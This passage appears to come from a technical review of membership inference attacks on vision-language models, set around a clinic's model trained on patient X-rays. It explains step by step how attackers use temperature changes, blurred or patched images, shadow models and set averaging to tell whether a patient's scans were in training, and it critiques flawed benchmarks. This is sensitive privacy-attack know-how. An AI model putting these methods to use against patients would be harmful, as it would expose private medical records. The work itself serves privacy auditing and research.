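An attacker who sees only the clinic model's drafted reports can compare the draft for a patient's X-ray with the patient's real report. Hu and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on LLaVA, a 2023 model, which they trained themselves so that they knew its members. They submitted 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. They measured how close each answer was to the true one using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. Members scored slightly higher on average, but the AUC was only 0.567.

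A weak result is unsurprising given how developers train these models. LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain 158,000 examples, and training passes over such data one to three times, compared with hundreds of times for older image classifiers, so each example affects the model only slightly. Hu and colleagues strengthened the signal without needing extra access by varying the temperature and testing many examples together.

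### Temperature sensitivity

The softmax formula divides each token's score by the temperature $T$. At $T = 1$ the gaps between scores are unchanged, but $T = 0.1$ makes them ten times larger, so a token with a modest lead gets almost all the probability.

Hu and colleagues give an example with nine candidate tokens. For a member, the true token has a probability of 0.93 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.17 at $T = 1$. For a non-member, it has 0.29 and 0.13. Simple scores reproduce these figures. Suppose that the member's true token leads eight equal rivals by 0.47. Its probabilities at the two temperatures are then

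$$\frac{1}{1 + 8e^{-0.47/0.1}} = 0.93 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 8e^{-0.47}} = 0.17$$

If the non-member's true token ties with two rivals and leads the other six by 0.25, they are

$$\frac{1}{3 + 6e^{-0.25/0.1}} = 0.29 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{3 + 6e^{-0.25}} = 0.13$$

Raising the temperature lowers the probability of the member's token by 0.76 and that of the non-member's token by only 0.16. An attacker who sees only text cannot read these probabilities but can see their effect. At a low temperature, the model's answers about a member stay close to the true answer, and as the temperature rises, they move away from it faster than answers about a non-member do. LLaVA showed this pattern on average, but members and non-members overlapped so much that a single example was still hard to classify.

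The overlap is expected because temperature sensitivity measures how strongly the model prefers one token over the rest. Training on an example can cause a strong preference, but so can a stock phrase, which also produces a low loss.

### Why a set is easier to judge than one example

In set-level inference, the attacker tests a group of examples that are either all members or all non-members, such as one patient's scans. Suppose that members have an average score of $\mu_1$, that non-members have an average of $\mu_0$, and that individual scores in both groups vary around the average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The separation between the groups is

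$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

Averaging $n$ independent scores leaves $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The separation therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$:

$$d_n = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\, d$$

If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is $\Phi(d_n/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUC of 0.567 for single examples corresponds to a $d$ of 0.24. Averaging scores should raise the AUC to 0.65 with five examples, 0.77 with 20 and 0.95 with 100.

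The calculation assumes independent scores, and one patient's scans are not independent. They show the same anatomy, and the same radiologist may have written several of the reports. If any two scores in a set have correlation $\rho$, the separation becomes

$$d_n = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, 20 scans multiply the separation by 2.0 instead of 4.5, and the AUC reaches 0.63 instead of 0.77. No number of scans could multiply the separation by more than 2.2. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with a lung cancer patient who has frequent X-rays, but they built their test sets by drawing examples at random from the whole dataset. Their results therefore probably overstate what the same number of scans from one person would reveal.

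The clinic may also have used only some of a patient's scans. If a share $h$ of the examples in every set has the wrong membership status, the gap between the averages is multiplied by $1 - 2h$, so a share of 20% leaves 60% of the gap. In experiments with sets of 100 examples, the AUC stayed above 0.8 as long as this share was below 20%.

Averaging scores over many images makes any systematic difference between two groups easier to detect, whatever its cause. If the non-members are newer photographs than the members, and this alone shifts their scores slightly, averaging over large enough sets will separate the groups almost perfectly even if the model has memorised nothing.

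### Four attackers with less and less to work with

Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by splitting each dataset at random into members and non-members. They tested LLaVA, whose fine-tuning updates both the projector and the language model, and MiniGPT-4, also from 2023, which trains only the projector. They used about 14,000 examples for MiniGPT-4, most of which they generated themselves. The table gives AUCs for the version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model.

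| What the attacker has | Reasoning questions, 20 examples | Reasoning questions, 100 examples | Image descriptions, 20 examples | Image descriptions, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.993 |
| Reference set of non-members | 0.934 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.964 |
| Target set only | 0.790 | 0.944 | 0.637 | 0.833 |
| Images only | – | – | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Reasoning questions leak more because they have many acceptable answers, so an answer close to the training text is stronger evidence that the model trained on that text. Descriptions of an image tend to resemble each other whether or not the model trained on it. Radiology reports are mostly description, so the two right-hand columns better indicate how much leakage to expect in clinical use.

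The attacker with a shadow model needs data from the same source as the clinic's and the means to fine-tune a VLM. The attacker trains the shadow model on part of the data, keeps the rest as non-members, and draws many sets from each part. For every set, the attacker queries the shadow model at 8 or 16 temperatures and records the mean and variance of the similarity between its answers and the true ones. The attacker then trains a small neural network to distinguish member sets from non-member sets using these statistics, queries the clinic's model about the patient's set in the same way, and gives the results to the network.

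On LLaVA's reasoning questions, this attack was right more than 80% of the time with sets of five and about 90% with sets of ten. Hu and colleagues also report an AUC above 0.8 with five examples. Averaging the plain similarity score would give 0.65, so the attack must also be using a better signal. Part of the improvement comes from the temperatures and the type of question, and part from replacing the embedding model with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that two texts share. A capable VLM gets the meaning right for non-members too, and the effect of training shows mainly in which synonyms it chooses.

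MiniGPT-4 leaked less, as expected given how few of its parameters were trained. With sets of 40, the attack was right 88.5% of the time. When the attacker had only a quarter as much training data as the target, the share of member sets it caught fell from 82% to 63%, but its precision rose from 94% to 98%. A shadow model with less data overfits more, so the attacker expects members to score higher than they do. An attacker short of data would therefore miss more patients without wrongly flagging more non-members.

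An attacker without a shadow model can compare the patient's set with a reference set of known non-members. The attacker queries the target model once about each example at a low temperature and computes the similarity scores. A z-test then measures whether the target set's average $\bar{s}_t$ exceeds the reference set's average $\bar{s}_r$ by more than chance would explain:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_t - \bar{s}_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2/g_t + \sigma_r^2/g_r}}, \qquad p = 1 - \Phi(z)$$

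Here $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the scores, and $g_t$ and $g_r$ are the numbers of examples. A small $p$ suggests membership. If the average scores are 0.80 and 0.76, both standard deviations are 0.08 and each set has 20 examples, then $z$ is 1.58 and $p$ is 0.057, just above the customary limit of 0.05. With 50 examples in each set, $p$ falls to 0.006. Hu and colleagues found that the test sometimes missed many member sets at a limit of 0.05, so they report AUCs and leave the choice of limit to the attacker.

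A larger reference set can also improve the attack on a patient with few scans, because it shrinks the second term under the root in the formula. In one experiment with ten target examples, enlarging the reference set from 10 to 80 raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.79.

Hu and colleagues suggest that attackers could use data published after the model's release as non-members. This guarantees that the model was not trained on the data, but it may make the comparison invalid. If the clinic has since bought a new scanner or changed its report template, $p$ could be small for reasons unrelated to training. Hu and colleagues drew both sets from the same shuffled dataset, so their experiments do not test this case, and they leave the effect of such differences to future work.

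The test also works with known members as the reference. Hu and colleagues then treat a large $p$ as a sign of membership and get similar AUCs. This version is less reliable for small sets, where $p$ is often large whether or not the examples are members.

An attacker without a reference set can compare the target set with itself. The attacker asks every question at temperatures 0.1 and 1.6, then uses the z-test to measure how much the answers' similarity to the true answers drops at the higher temperature. A larger drop suggests membership. Almost any set shows a significant drop, so the usual 0.05 threshold can't separate members from non-members, and the $p$-value is useful only for ranking sets against each other. Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity for this attack. On reasoning questions, its AUC was 0.67 with 20 examples and only 0.69 with 100, whereas embeddings reached 0.944.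 Answers at high temperatures are often garbled, and embeddings capture that loss of meaning better.

An attacker who has only images has no true answers to compare with the model's, so they compare the model's answers with each other. They ask the model to describe each image ten times at a temperature of 0.5, measure the similarity of all 45 pairs of descriptions, and average the results over the set of images. The assumption is that a model describes its training images more consistently than other images. The attack works best at intermediate temperatures, because the descriptions of every image are nearly identical at low temperatures and vary widely at high ones. The AUC was 0.60 with 20 images, 0.72 with 100 and 0.85 with 300.

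These three results fit the square-root rule closely. Under that rule, an AUC of 0.60 with 20 images implies about 0.52 with one image, 0.71 with 100 and 0.84 with 300. The attack on 300 images needs 3,000 queries to amplify a signal that is barely detectable in any single image. Few patients have 300 scans, so this attack is more useful to someone whose dataset was stolen than to someone spying on a patient.

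Longer texts made perplexity a stronger signal, but they weaken all the attacks that compare the model's answers with the true text. With sets of 20, the reference attack's AUC fell from 0.89 for answers of 300 to 400 characters to 0.78 for answers of 1,100 to 1,200. To compute loss or perplexity, an attacker supplies the true text, so every token is scored after the correct beginning. A model that writes its own answer will eventually choose a different word, and everything after that builds on the difference. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing only the first part of an answer, which would be easy to do with a long radiology report.

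They also suggest that services fix the temperature or limit its range. With sets of 200, the two-temperature attack on LLaVA had an AUC of 0.99 at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.6 but only 0.73 at 0.1 and 0.5. Limiting the range would do little against an attacker with a reference set, who needs only one low temperature.

### Getting more from a single image

A patient with one X-ray gives an attacker nothing to average. Four newer attacks try to extract a stronger signal from a single image, without needing its true description. Each reads a different signal:

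| Signal | What the attacker needs besides answers | Queries per image | AUC for one image, LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of hidden details | An image segmentation model and language models | About 17 | 0.598 |
| Response to blur | A text-embedding model | 2 | 0.652 |
| Response to an added distraction | 50 known members and 50 known non-members | 10 | 0.671 |
| Match between image and description | CLIP, a public model that scores such matches, and known non-members to set a threshold | 1 | 0.821 |

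The attacks test whether an image was anywhere in a model's training data, without distinguishing fine-tuning data from the rest. All four AUCs come from the earlier benchmark, which uses MS COCO images as members and newer Flickr images as non-members, so each may reflect both memorisation and differences between old and new photographs.

### Hiding or blurring part of the image

*Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns an image into a multiple-choice test. Software finds the main objects and covers one with a black patch, and a language model proposes plausible alternatives to the hidden object. If the patch hides a bowl on a table, the options might be a bowl, a cup and a plate. Other questions show the picture in grey and ask for an object's original colour.

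Common sense is enough to answer some of these questions. To find them, the attack uses a language model to check, from a text description of the masked picture, whether each wrong option would fit. It favours questions whose wrong options are all believable and whose hidden object is central to the picture. It then puts each remaining question to the target model four times and uses the share of correct answers as the membership score.

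Yin and colleagues also ran a test in which all the images came from one collection, COCO-Stuff. They used DAM, a VLM that describes marked regions of an image and whose training data are public, and compared 200 images from its training set with 200 others. They got an AUC of 0.584. Hu and colleagues' image-only attack scored 0.502 with word overlap and 0.489 with embeddings, and a later audit on matched data also found that attack near chance.

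With 200 images in each group, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.03, so 0.584 is probably a small but real signal. Given that margin, the image-only result does not contradict Hu and colleagues, whose figures imply about 0.52 for one image. Min-K%, which uses token probabilities, reached 0.743 on the same images, so an attacker who loses access to those probabilities loses most of the signal.

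DAM's errors partly support the idea that the questions test memory. It recovered hidden content most often in regions annotated in its training data, less often in other parts of the training images, and least often in images from outside the training set. The comparison within training images is weaker evidence than the comparison with outside images, because annotators may have marked the clearest objects, which are also the easiest to guess.

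The results for commercial models are less informative. Yin and colleagues report AUCs between 0.561 and 0.572 for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, but with only 100 images in each group, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.04. They also counted every photograph uploaded before July 2024 as a member, although they list the models' knowledge cutoffs as between August 2023 and early 2024. Some of these photographs were therefore too new to be in the training data, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the rest were in it.

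The method would work poorly on medical images. Yin and colleagues expect difficulties with medical scans, where few objects have clear outlines. Questions about original colours also make no sense for X-rays.

In *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use blurring, which does not require the image to contain separate objects. They assume that a model can still make sense of a training image when some detail is missing. An attacker who sees only the model's text asks for a concise description of the image and of a heavily blurred copy, then measures how similar the two descriptions are. On the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, the attack reached an AUC of 0.652 and a true-positive rate of 13.7% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

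An attacker with the weights can compare the two images' vectors directly, and doing so raised the AUC to 0.881. Wu and colleagues also took the vectors straight from the vision encoder, before the projector, and got 0.885. LLaVA's developers had frozen that encoder, so its output cannot depend on LLaVA's training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that the encoder's earlier training data included the member images. Visual differences between COCO photographs and recent Flickr uploads would explain the result equally well.

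Their attack also fails when the non-members are pictures that the image generator DALL-E 2 made to resemble the members. Many of these pictures withstand corruption better than the originals, whether or not the original was a member, so resistance to blur depends heavily on the picture itself. If the clinic froze its vision encoder, as Google did for MedGemma 1.5, the encoder holds no trace of the clinic's patients. Any trace the text-only attack found would have to come from the parts the clinic trained.

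### Adding a distraction or checking the description

Tang, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DistractMIA*, add a small patch with unrelated content to an otherwise unchanged image. They expect a model's description of a member to stay the same, and its description of a non-member to shift more easily toward the patch. The attacker first searches for a patch design, size and position that separate 50 known members from 50 known non-members. The attacker then asks the model for five descriptions of the original image and five of the altered one.

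For each version, $S$ is the average share of words that two descriptions have in common, and $M$ is the share of descriptions that mention the patch. The score for a version $z$ is

$$G(z) = 0.7\, S(z) - 0.3\, M(z)$$

and the membership score is the change that the patch causes, $A = G(\text{altered}) - G(\text{original})$. Suppose that $S$ is 0.60 and $M$ is zero for the original image, so $G$ is 0.42. If $S$ falls to 0.58 with the patch and one description in five mentions it, $G$ is 0.35 and $A$ is −0.07. If $S$ falls to 0.50 and four in five mention it, $G$ is 0.11 and $A$ is −0.31. The attack would rate the first image as the more likely member.

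Averaged over three VLMs, the AUC on the Flickr benchmark was 0.675 for one image, 0.916 for sets of ten and 0.989 for sets of 30. From the single-image AUC, the square-root rule predicts 0.92 and 0.99 for the sets, so their higher AUCs add no evidence that the attack detects training. They would look the same if the difference in source caused the whole signal. The patch search used only COCO images, so it could not adapt the patch to that difference, but the difference remains in the test data.

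On a benchmark that pairs images from the models' general training data with similar images generated by DALL-E, the average AUC was 0.551 for one image and 0.753 for sets of 30. Members and non-members match better in content on this benchmark, but they still come from different sources, since the members are photographs and the non-members are generated.

Tang and colleagues also reran the hidden-detail attack and got much weaker results than Yin and colleagues, who invented it. For sets of 30 Flickr images on LLaVA, they report an AUC of 0.639, compared with the original 0.942. The attack is hard to reproduce because it has so many components, including several outside models, and a ranking of these methods from one group's experiments deserves little trust.

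The distraction attack comes closest to the clinic's case. On LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, with images from biomedical articles, it reached an AUC of 0.692 for a single image, compared with 0.523 for perplexity. Calibration would be the main obstacle for an outsider, because an insurer is unlikely to know of 50 scans that the clinic certainly trained on, although a former employee might.

*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the simplest of the four attacks, which also has the highest AUC. The attacker asks the model for one accurate description of an image and uses CLIP to score how well the description matches the image. A better match suggests membership, on the theory that models describe training images in more accurate detail. With 300 member and 300 non-member photographs, the AUC on LLaVA 1.5 was 0.821.

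An earlier result makes it doubtful that this figure measures memorisation. Hu and colleagues adapted an older attack that also measures how well images and text match, and found it entirely ineffective on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They argue that a modern VLM describes an image correctly whether or not it trained on it. Their members and non-members came from the same source, while the newer test compared COCO photographs with recent Flickr ones. Li and colleagues illustrate their idea with a non-member image of a toy tractor, which LLaVA describes as a real one, but the picture may simply be difficult. Describing the same photographs with a model trained on neither group would show whether the COCO ones are just easier to describe.

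The attack's decision rule can also mislabel many non-members, because it labels an image a member if its score exceeds the average score of a reference set of non-members. If those scores are roughly symmetric around their average, about half of all non-members will exceed it too. With bell-shaped scores and an AUC of 0.821, the rule would catch about 90% of members. In the earlier list of 10,000 people, 100 of them members, it would correctly flag about 90 people and wrongly flag about 4,950, a precision below 2%.

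## How much of the measured leakage is real, and why fine-tuning raises it

The AUCs of the four single-image attacks come from the Flickr set of the VL-MIA benchmark, where the members are old COCO photographs and the non-members are newer ones. One way to check what such AUCs measure is to run a blind classifier, which gets the candidate images or texts but nothing that the VLM produces. If it can separate members from non-members, the two groups have a distribution shift between them, and an attack may be detecting that shift instead of whether the VLM was trained on a candidate.

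*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) ran this test on existing benchmarks for large general models. Simple blind classifiers reliably separated the groups, and the paper concluded that the published evaluations could not be trusted. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) then did a similar audit for VLMs.

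### What a classifier can tell without the model

Zhu and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, on half of the 600 images in each of VL-MIA's two image sets and tested it on the other half. On the Flickr set, the classifier had an AUC of 0.991 and identified 97.4% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. On the other set, which pairs training images with DALL-E pictures made from the same captions, its AUC was 0.874. The best attack they ran on LLaVA 1.5 had AUCs of only 0.666 and 0.718 on the two sets.

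In the Flickr set, the classifier can use differences between older and newer photographs. COCO's photographs date from before 2014, at least a decade before the non-members. Zhu and colleagues ran an object detector over both groups and reduced each image to counts of its objects in 1,203 categories. The COCO photographs showed more wildlife and natural scenes, and the newer ones showed more man-made objects such as ships. A classifier given only these counts had an AUC of 0.820.

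On the DALL-E set, the same method scored 0.532, because the shared captions give the pictures similar content. The pictures differ in texture instead. The researchers measured how much each image varies at ten scales, from coarse shading to fine detail, and a simple classifier using those ten numbers scored 0.996.

Emelyanov and colleagues confirmed both results with other basic image features, which gave AUCs of 0.991 and 0.999. They also checked VL-MIA's texts, on which perplexity had scored highly. A blind classifier reached 0.849 on the 32-word texts and 0.955 on the 64-word texts, which supports the suspicion that GPT-4's style could account for most of perplexity's high scores.

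### Attacks that succeed when membership is the same

A blind classifier's success shows that a shift exists, but not that the attacks rely on it. The classifier is trained to find any difference between the groups, whereas an attack such as MaxRényi-K% applies a fixed formula and might still respond mainly to memorisation.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by recombining VL-MIA's images into two control sets. The first compares COCO photographs with web images from the LAION collection, all of them members. The second compares new Flickr photographs with DALL-E pictures, all of them non-members. An attack that detected membership would score about 0.5 on both. The table gives AUCs for MaxRényi-K%, computed on the positions of the instruction, for four VLMs with public training data. The last row is from a benchmark they later built with members and non-members from the same source.

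| Images compared | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo | Cambrian-1 | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO members, new Flickr non-members | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.991 |
| LAION members, DALL-E non-members | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.545 | 0.949 | 0.874 |
| COCO members, LAION members | 0.848 | 0.660 | 0.820 | 0.548 | 0.973 |
| New Flickr non-members, DALL-E non-members | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.996 |
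| COCO members, COCO non-members | 0.515 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.490 |

On LLaVA 1.5, the attack separates two groups of members better than it separates members from non-members. Another score, based on the gap between the most likely tokens, had an AUC of 0.017 on Cambrian-1 in the members-only comparison. Reversing this score would distinguish COCO from LAION almost perfectly.

The control sets use different pairs of sources than the original benchmark does, so they can't show how much of the 0.666 on Flickr is due to the shift. The first and last rows come closer to showing this, because both use COCO photographs as members and differ only in the source of the non-members. The AUC on LLaVA 1.5 falls from 0.666 to 0.515 when the non-members also come from COCO, so nearly all of the apparent signal came from the choice of non-members.

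### What remains with matched images

Zhu and colleagues built matched benchmarks from datasets where the VLM's developers had trained on the standard training split but not the test split. COCO met this condition for all four model families, as did three sets of questions about charts, documents and infographics for LLaVA-OneVision and three similar sets for Molmo. Zhu and colleagues took up to 300 images from each split.

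They checked the match with the blind classifier and with a measure of their own, WiRED, which needs no training. It compares the distance between members and non-members with the distance between two groups of members:

$$\text{WiRED} = \max_i \frac{D_i(A_1, B)}{D_i(A_1, A_2)}$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are separate samples of members, and $B$ is a sample of non-members of the same size. $D_i$ is an approximate Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The index $i$ indicates whether images are described by content or by texture, and the score is the larger of the two ratios. A score of 1 means that non-members are no further from members than members are from each other. VL-MIA's Flickr set scored 2.10, its DALL-E set 3.00 and the matched COCO set 0.97.

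None of the 52 combinations of score and model had an AUC above 0.568 on the matched COCO images. With 300 images in each group, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.02. A faint real signal is therefore possible, but the highest of 52 results is poor evidence for one. On the six other datasets, the highest AUC was 0.587, for infographics, where the blind classifier reached 0.570 without using the model.

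In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) addressed the further problem that membership labels can be wrong. LLaVA's vision encoder comes from OpenAI, which has not disclosed the encoder's training data, so that data may include supposed non-members. The researchers therefore trained their own LLaVA-style model entirely on public data and collected 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each stage of training. Besides perplexity, they tested Min-K% and MaxRényi-K% with several settings.

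| Training stage | Training data | Source of non-members | Blind AUC | Attack AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 2.32 billion image–text pairs | A different web collection | 0.554 | 0.450–0.526 |
| Projector | 558,000 image–text pairs | A different web collection | 0.583 | 0.407–0.513 |
| Instruction tuning | 665,000 conversations | Held-out part of the same dataset | 0.515 | 0.484–0.527 |

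At a false-positive rate of 5%, no attack identified more than 7.8% of members. The AUCs are too close to 0.5 to rank the training stages by how much they leak, though Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder may keep some traces of membership, that the projector is too small to contribute much, and that instruction tuning may overwrite earlier signals. The AUC furthest from chance, 0.407, came from the projector stage, where the blind classifier also did best, so it is probably explained by the different source of the non-members. The researchers removed only exact copies of files, so a resized copy of a training image could count as a non-member, which would push the results towards 0.5.

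The instruction-tuning row is the cleanest, and it shows that fine-tuning doesn't make every example detectable. The model was tuned on 665,000 conversations, and these attacks found no trace of an individual image. Miyamoto and colleagues did not test fine-tuning the finished model on a small private dataset.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activations might contain traces of membership that don't appear in its answers. Zhu and colleagues recorded the activations in the vision encoder and the language model while each VLM described the matched images, then trained classifiers to recognise members from them. On COCO the AUCs were mostly between 0.50 and 0.60, except for LLaVA-OneVision, which reached 0.65. They found that its training data contained many of the COCO images more than once. Members were no easier to recognise in larger versions of that model, with up to 72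 billion parameters. On the infographics the AUCs were around 0.73, but members and non-members in that set could also be separated slightly without the model.

Better classifiers might do better still, so Zhu and colleagues tried to estimate the limit for any classifier. The Bayes error is the error rate of an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of membership for every possible activation $x$:

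$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_k P(y = k \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true status and $k$ is either member or non-member. The Bayes error would be 50% if the activations carried no information about membership and the two groups were the same size, and zero if the activations always revealed membership.

These probabilities are unknown, so the researchers approximated the Bayes error. Their method groups nearby images that have the same label and counts them as correctly classified. It then guesses the labels of the remaining images from their neighbours, and the estimated Bayes error is the share of all images that it gets wrong. For most models and datasets the estimate was 20% to 30%, which suggests that even an ideal attack would be right only 70% to 80% of the time.

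A control experiment undermines the estimate. Zhu and colleagues applied the same procedure to activations from an EfficientNet that was not trained on any of the COCO images. Its activations can't reveal membership, so the error should have been close to 50%, but the estimate was 22.3%. The vision encoders of three of the four VLMs had higher estimated errors than this. With 600 images and activations of very high dimension, the procedure probably finds many neighbours that share a label by luck. The 20% to 30% range is therefore no evidence that a hidden signal exists, and it can't be used to estimate how strong one could be.

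The Bayes error is an average, so even a correct estimate can understate the risk to some patients. If activations reveal the status of half the images with 90% certainty and reveal nothing about the other half, the Bayes error is 30%, but an attacker could still confidently infer the status of half the images. The estimate also covers only what the model does while describing an image. An attacker with the true report, several images of the same patient or access to the weights has more information.

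### Three conditions under which inference works

Zhu and colleagues trace the poor results on matched images to three features of large VLMs. Developers often train on each example only once. They also replace the original captions with new ones that outsiders don't have. Finally, images vary so much in content and quality that this variation outweighs any effect of training. The researchers then changed each condition in turn.

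They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA for ten epochs on charts from ChartQA and scanned documents from DocVQA. LLaVA-OneVision wrote the descriptions used as training text. In one setting, the attacker had only the image and scored the model's own description of it. In the other, the attacker also had the true training text. Each cell gives the AUC and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

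| Dataset and score | 10 epochs, text unknown | 3 epochs, text known |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, perplexity | 0.608, 16.3% | 0.782, 8.3% |
| ChartQA, Min-K% | 0.609, 16.7% | 0.787, 14.3% |
| DocVQA, perplexity | 0.652, 18.7% | 0.753, 19.0% |
| DocVQA, Min-K% | 0.652, 18.7% | 0.762, 26.7% |

Early in fine-tuning, attacks without the text were close to random guessing. Their later improvement is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups of images, because only the amount of training changed. Knowing the text helped the attacks more than seven additional epochs did. The known-text figures are a little less certain, because LLaVA-OneVision had been trained on both datasets and may have described familiar images slightly differently. Scoring the same texts with LLaVA before fine-tuning would show whether it did.

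On ChartQA, knowing the text raises the AUC of perplexity from 0.608 to 0.782 but halves the share of members caught at a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, in the earlier list of 10,000 people, 100 of them members, the attack with the higher AUC would correctly flag 8 people and wrongly flag 495.

For the third condition, the researchers averaged scores over sets of up to 100 images, and AUCs that were barely above chance for one image rose markedly. Part of this rise may be an artefact. They drew the sets with replacement from the same few hundred images, and with 300 images in each group, the two groups' average scores typically differ by about 0.08 standard deviations by chance. When scores are averaged over sets of 100, this difference grows to 0.8 standard deviations of the set averages, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.72 even if the model has memorised nothing. Hu and colleagues'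 results for sets are better evidence because they shuffled a much larger dataset.

### Later tests on small fine-tuning sets

How much a fine-tuned model leaks also depends on the data and on the attacker's access. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with LoRA for five epochs on 1,000 examples and held out another 1,000 at random. An attack using only the loss had an AUC of 0.909 on fashion photographs with product descriptions and 0.528 on medical images with reports.

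The loss-based attack missed much of what the medical model had retained. The researchers also computed each example's gradients and compared their direction with the average for known members. This raised the AUC on the medical data to 0.801, although the attack found only 14.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The attack requires the model's weights and a reference set of known members and non-members, so it suits an auditor inside the clinic better than an insurer. Leakage grew with model size, reaching an AUC of 0.878 at seven billion parameters. It did not shrink when the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, so a clinic can't rely on adding a few thousand records to hide any one of them.

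Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, show that an attacker without the weights can also do much better than a plain loss threshold. They fine-tuned three VLMs on 600 business documents, half of them real invoices and half synthetic, and attacked them after a single epoch. Most attacks on VLMs are population attacks, which use one decision rule for every example. Theirs, called LIBRA, is a per-example attack that asks how the same document scores on models that never trained on it:

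$$z(x) = \frac{S(x) - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

$S(x)$ is the target model's score for document $x$, based on the probability of the correct answers to questions about it, and $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the document's scores on the comparison models. Like calibration against the base model, subtracting $\mu(x)$ corrects for documents that are easy for any model. Training many comparison models would take a lot of compute, so LIBRA fine-tunes only one, on similar data. It saves that model's added LoRA matrices at intervals, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws 15 sets of matrices from that distribution to serve as comparison models.

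For real invoices, the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 3% were:

| Attack | Idefics2 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score threshold for all documents | 4.0% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Min-K% | 5.7% | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| LIBRA, questions and answers known | 38.0% | 38.3% | 14.0% |
| LIBRA, questions reworded | 33.0% | 24.7% | 11.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues selected similar-looking documents before splitting them at random into members and non-members, so a distribution shift is unlikely to explain the leakage. The synthetic invoices can't have been in the base models' training data, so earlier exposure doesn't explain why LIBRA identified 16% to 32% of the members among them. One epoch of fine-tuning was enough for the attack to work partly because each invoice came with several questions, so the model saw the same image repeatedly and the attacker could average over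 the questions. Nguyen and colleagues present the last row as an attack with only the image, but the reworded questions were based on the original ones. An attacker who had to invent questions would probably do worse.

Their medical test used SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, and defined membership by question, so the same scan could appear among both members and non-members with different questions. The AUCs were at most 0.583, which shows that it is hard to tell which questions a developer used about a scan. The test doesn't measure whether an attacker could tell that the patient was in the data at all.

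### What this means for a clinic

The conditions that make inference work are common in private fine-tuning. A clinic may train for several epochs on only a few thousand records, and returning patients contribute several similar images. The text is also easier to obtain than a large developer's rewritten captions, because patients can often get their own reports and a referring doctor or an insurer may hold copies. Someone with a scan but no report would do worse, with results closer to the 0.61 and 0.65 that perplexity reached on the LoRA models after ten epochs.

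Membership can be harder to detect when the training set is large. The Indian X-ray examples in MedGemma 1.5's training data are close in number to the 665,000 conversations that left no detectable trace in Miyamoto and colleagues' tests. One of those X-ray patients is probably harder to find than a patient of a clinic that fine-tuned on 1,000 records. However, none of these studies ran a per-example attack, using the patient's own report, on a model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples.

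### Checks to make on a reported score

The source of the non-members matters most. The safest design is to split one dataset at random into members and non-members before training. If that is impossible, Miyamoto and colleagues recommend collecting both groups from similar sources and periods, running a blind test on the images, and rebuilding the dataset if the blind AUC is high. A low blind AUC is weaker evidence than a high one, because it depends on which features the classifier uses. On VL-MIA's DALL-E set, their classifier reached only 0.729 with features from a general image model, while the ten texture measurements had already given 0.996. If the attack uses text, a blind test should cover the text too.

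A further control for a fine-tuned model is to run the same attack on the base model. Fine-tuning cannot have caused any separation that already appears in the base model. If a paper reports a score of 0.75 after fine-tuning and the base model scores 0.70 on the same examples, most of the result has a cause other than fine-tuning.

It also helps to check what a paper counts as a member, because a result about question–answer pairs doesn't carry over to patients. Another thing to check is whether the attacker had the true text, the model's weights or known members. A paper that tries dozens of scores and settings and reports the best combination should confirm it on examples that weren't used to choose it.

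An attack's reported false-positive rate may not hold once the attacker has to set the threshold in advance. When Nguyen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each document, intended to allow 3% false positives, LIBRA wrongly flagged 12.7% of non-members.

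## Testing whether a particular person was in the training data

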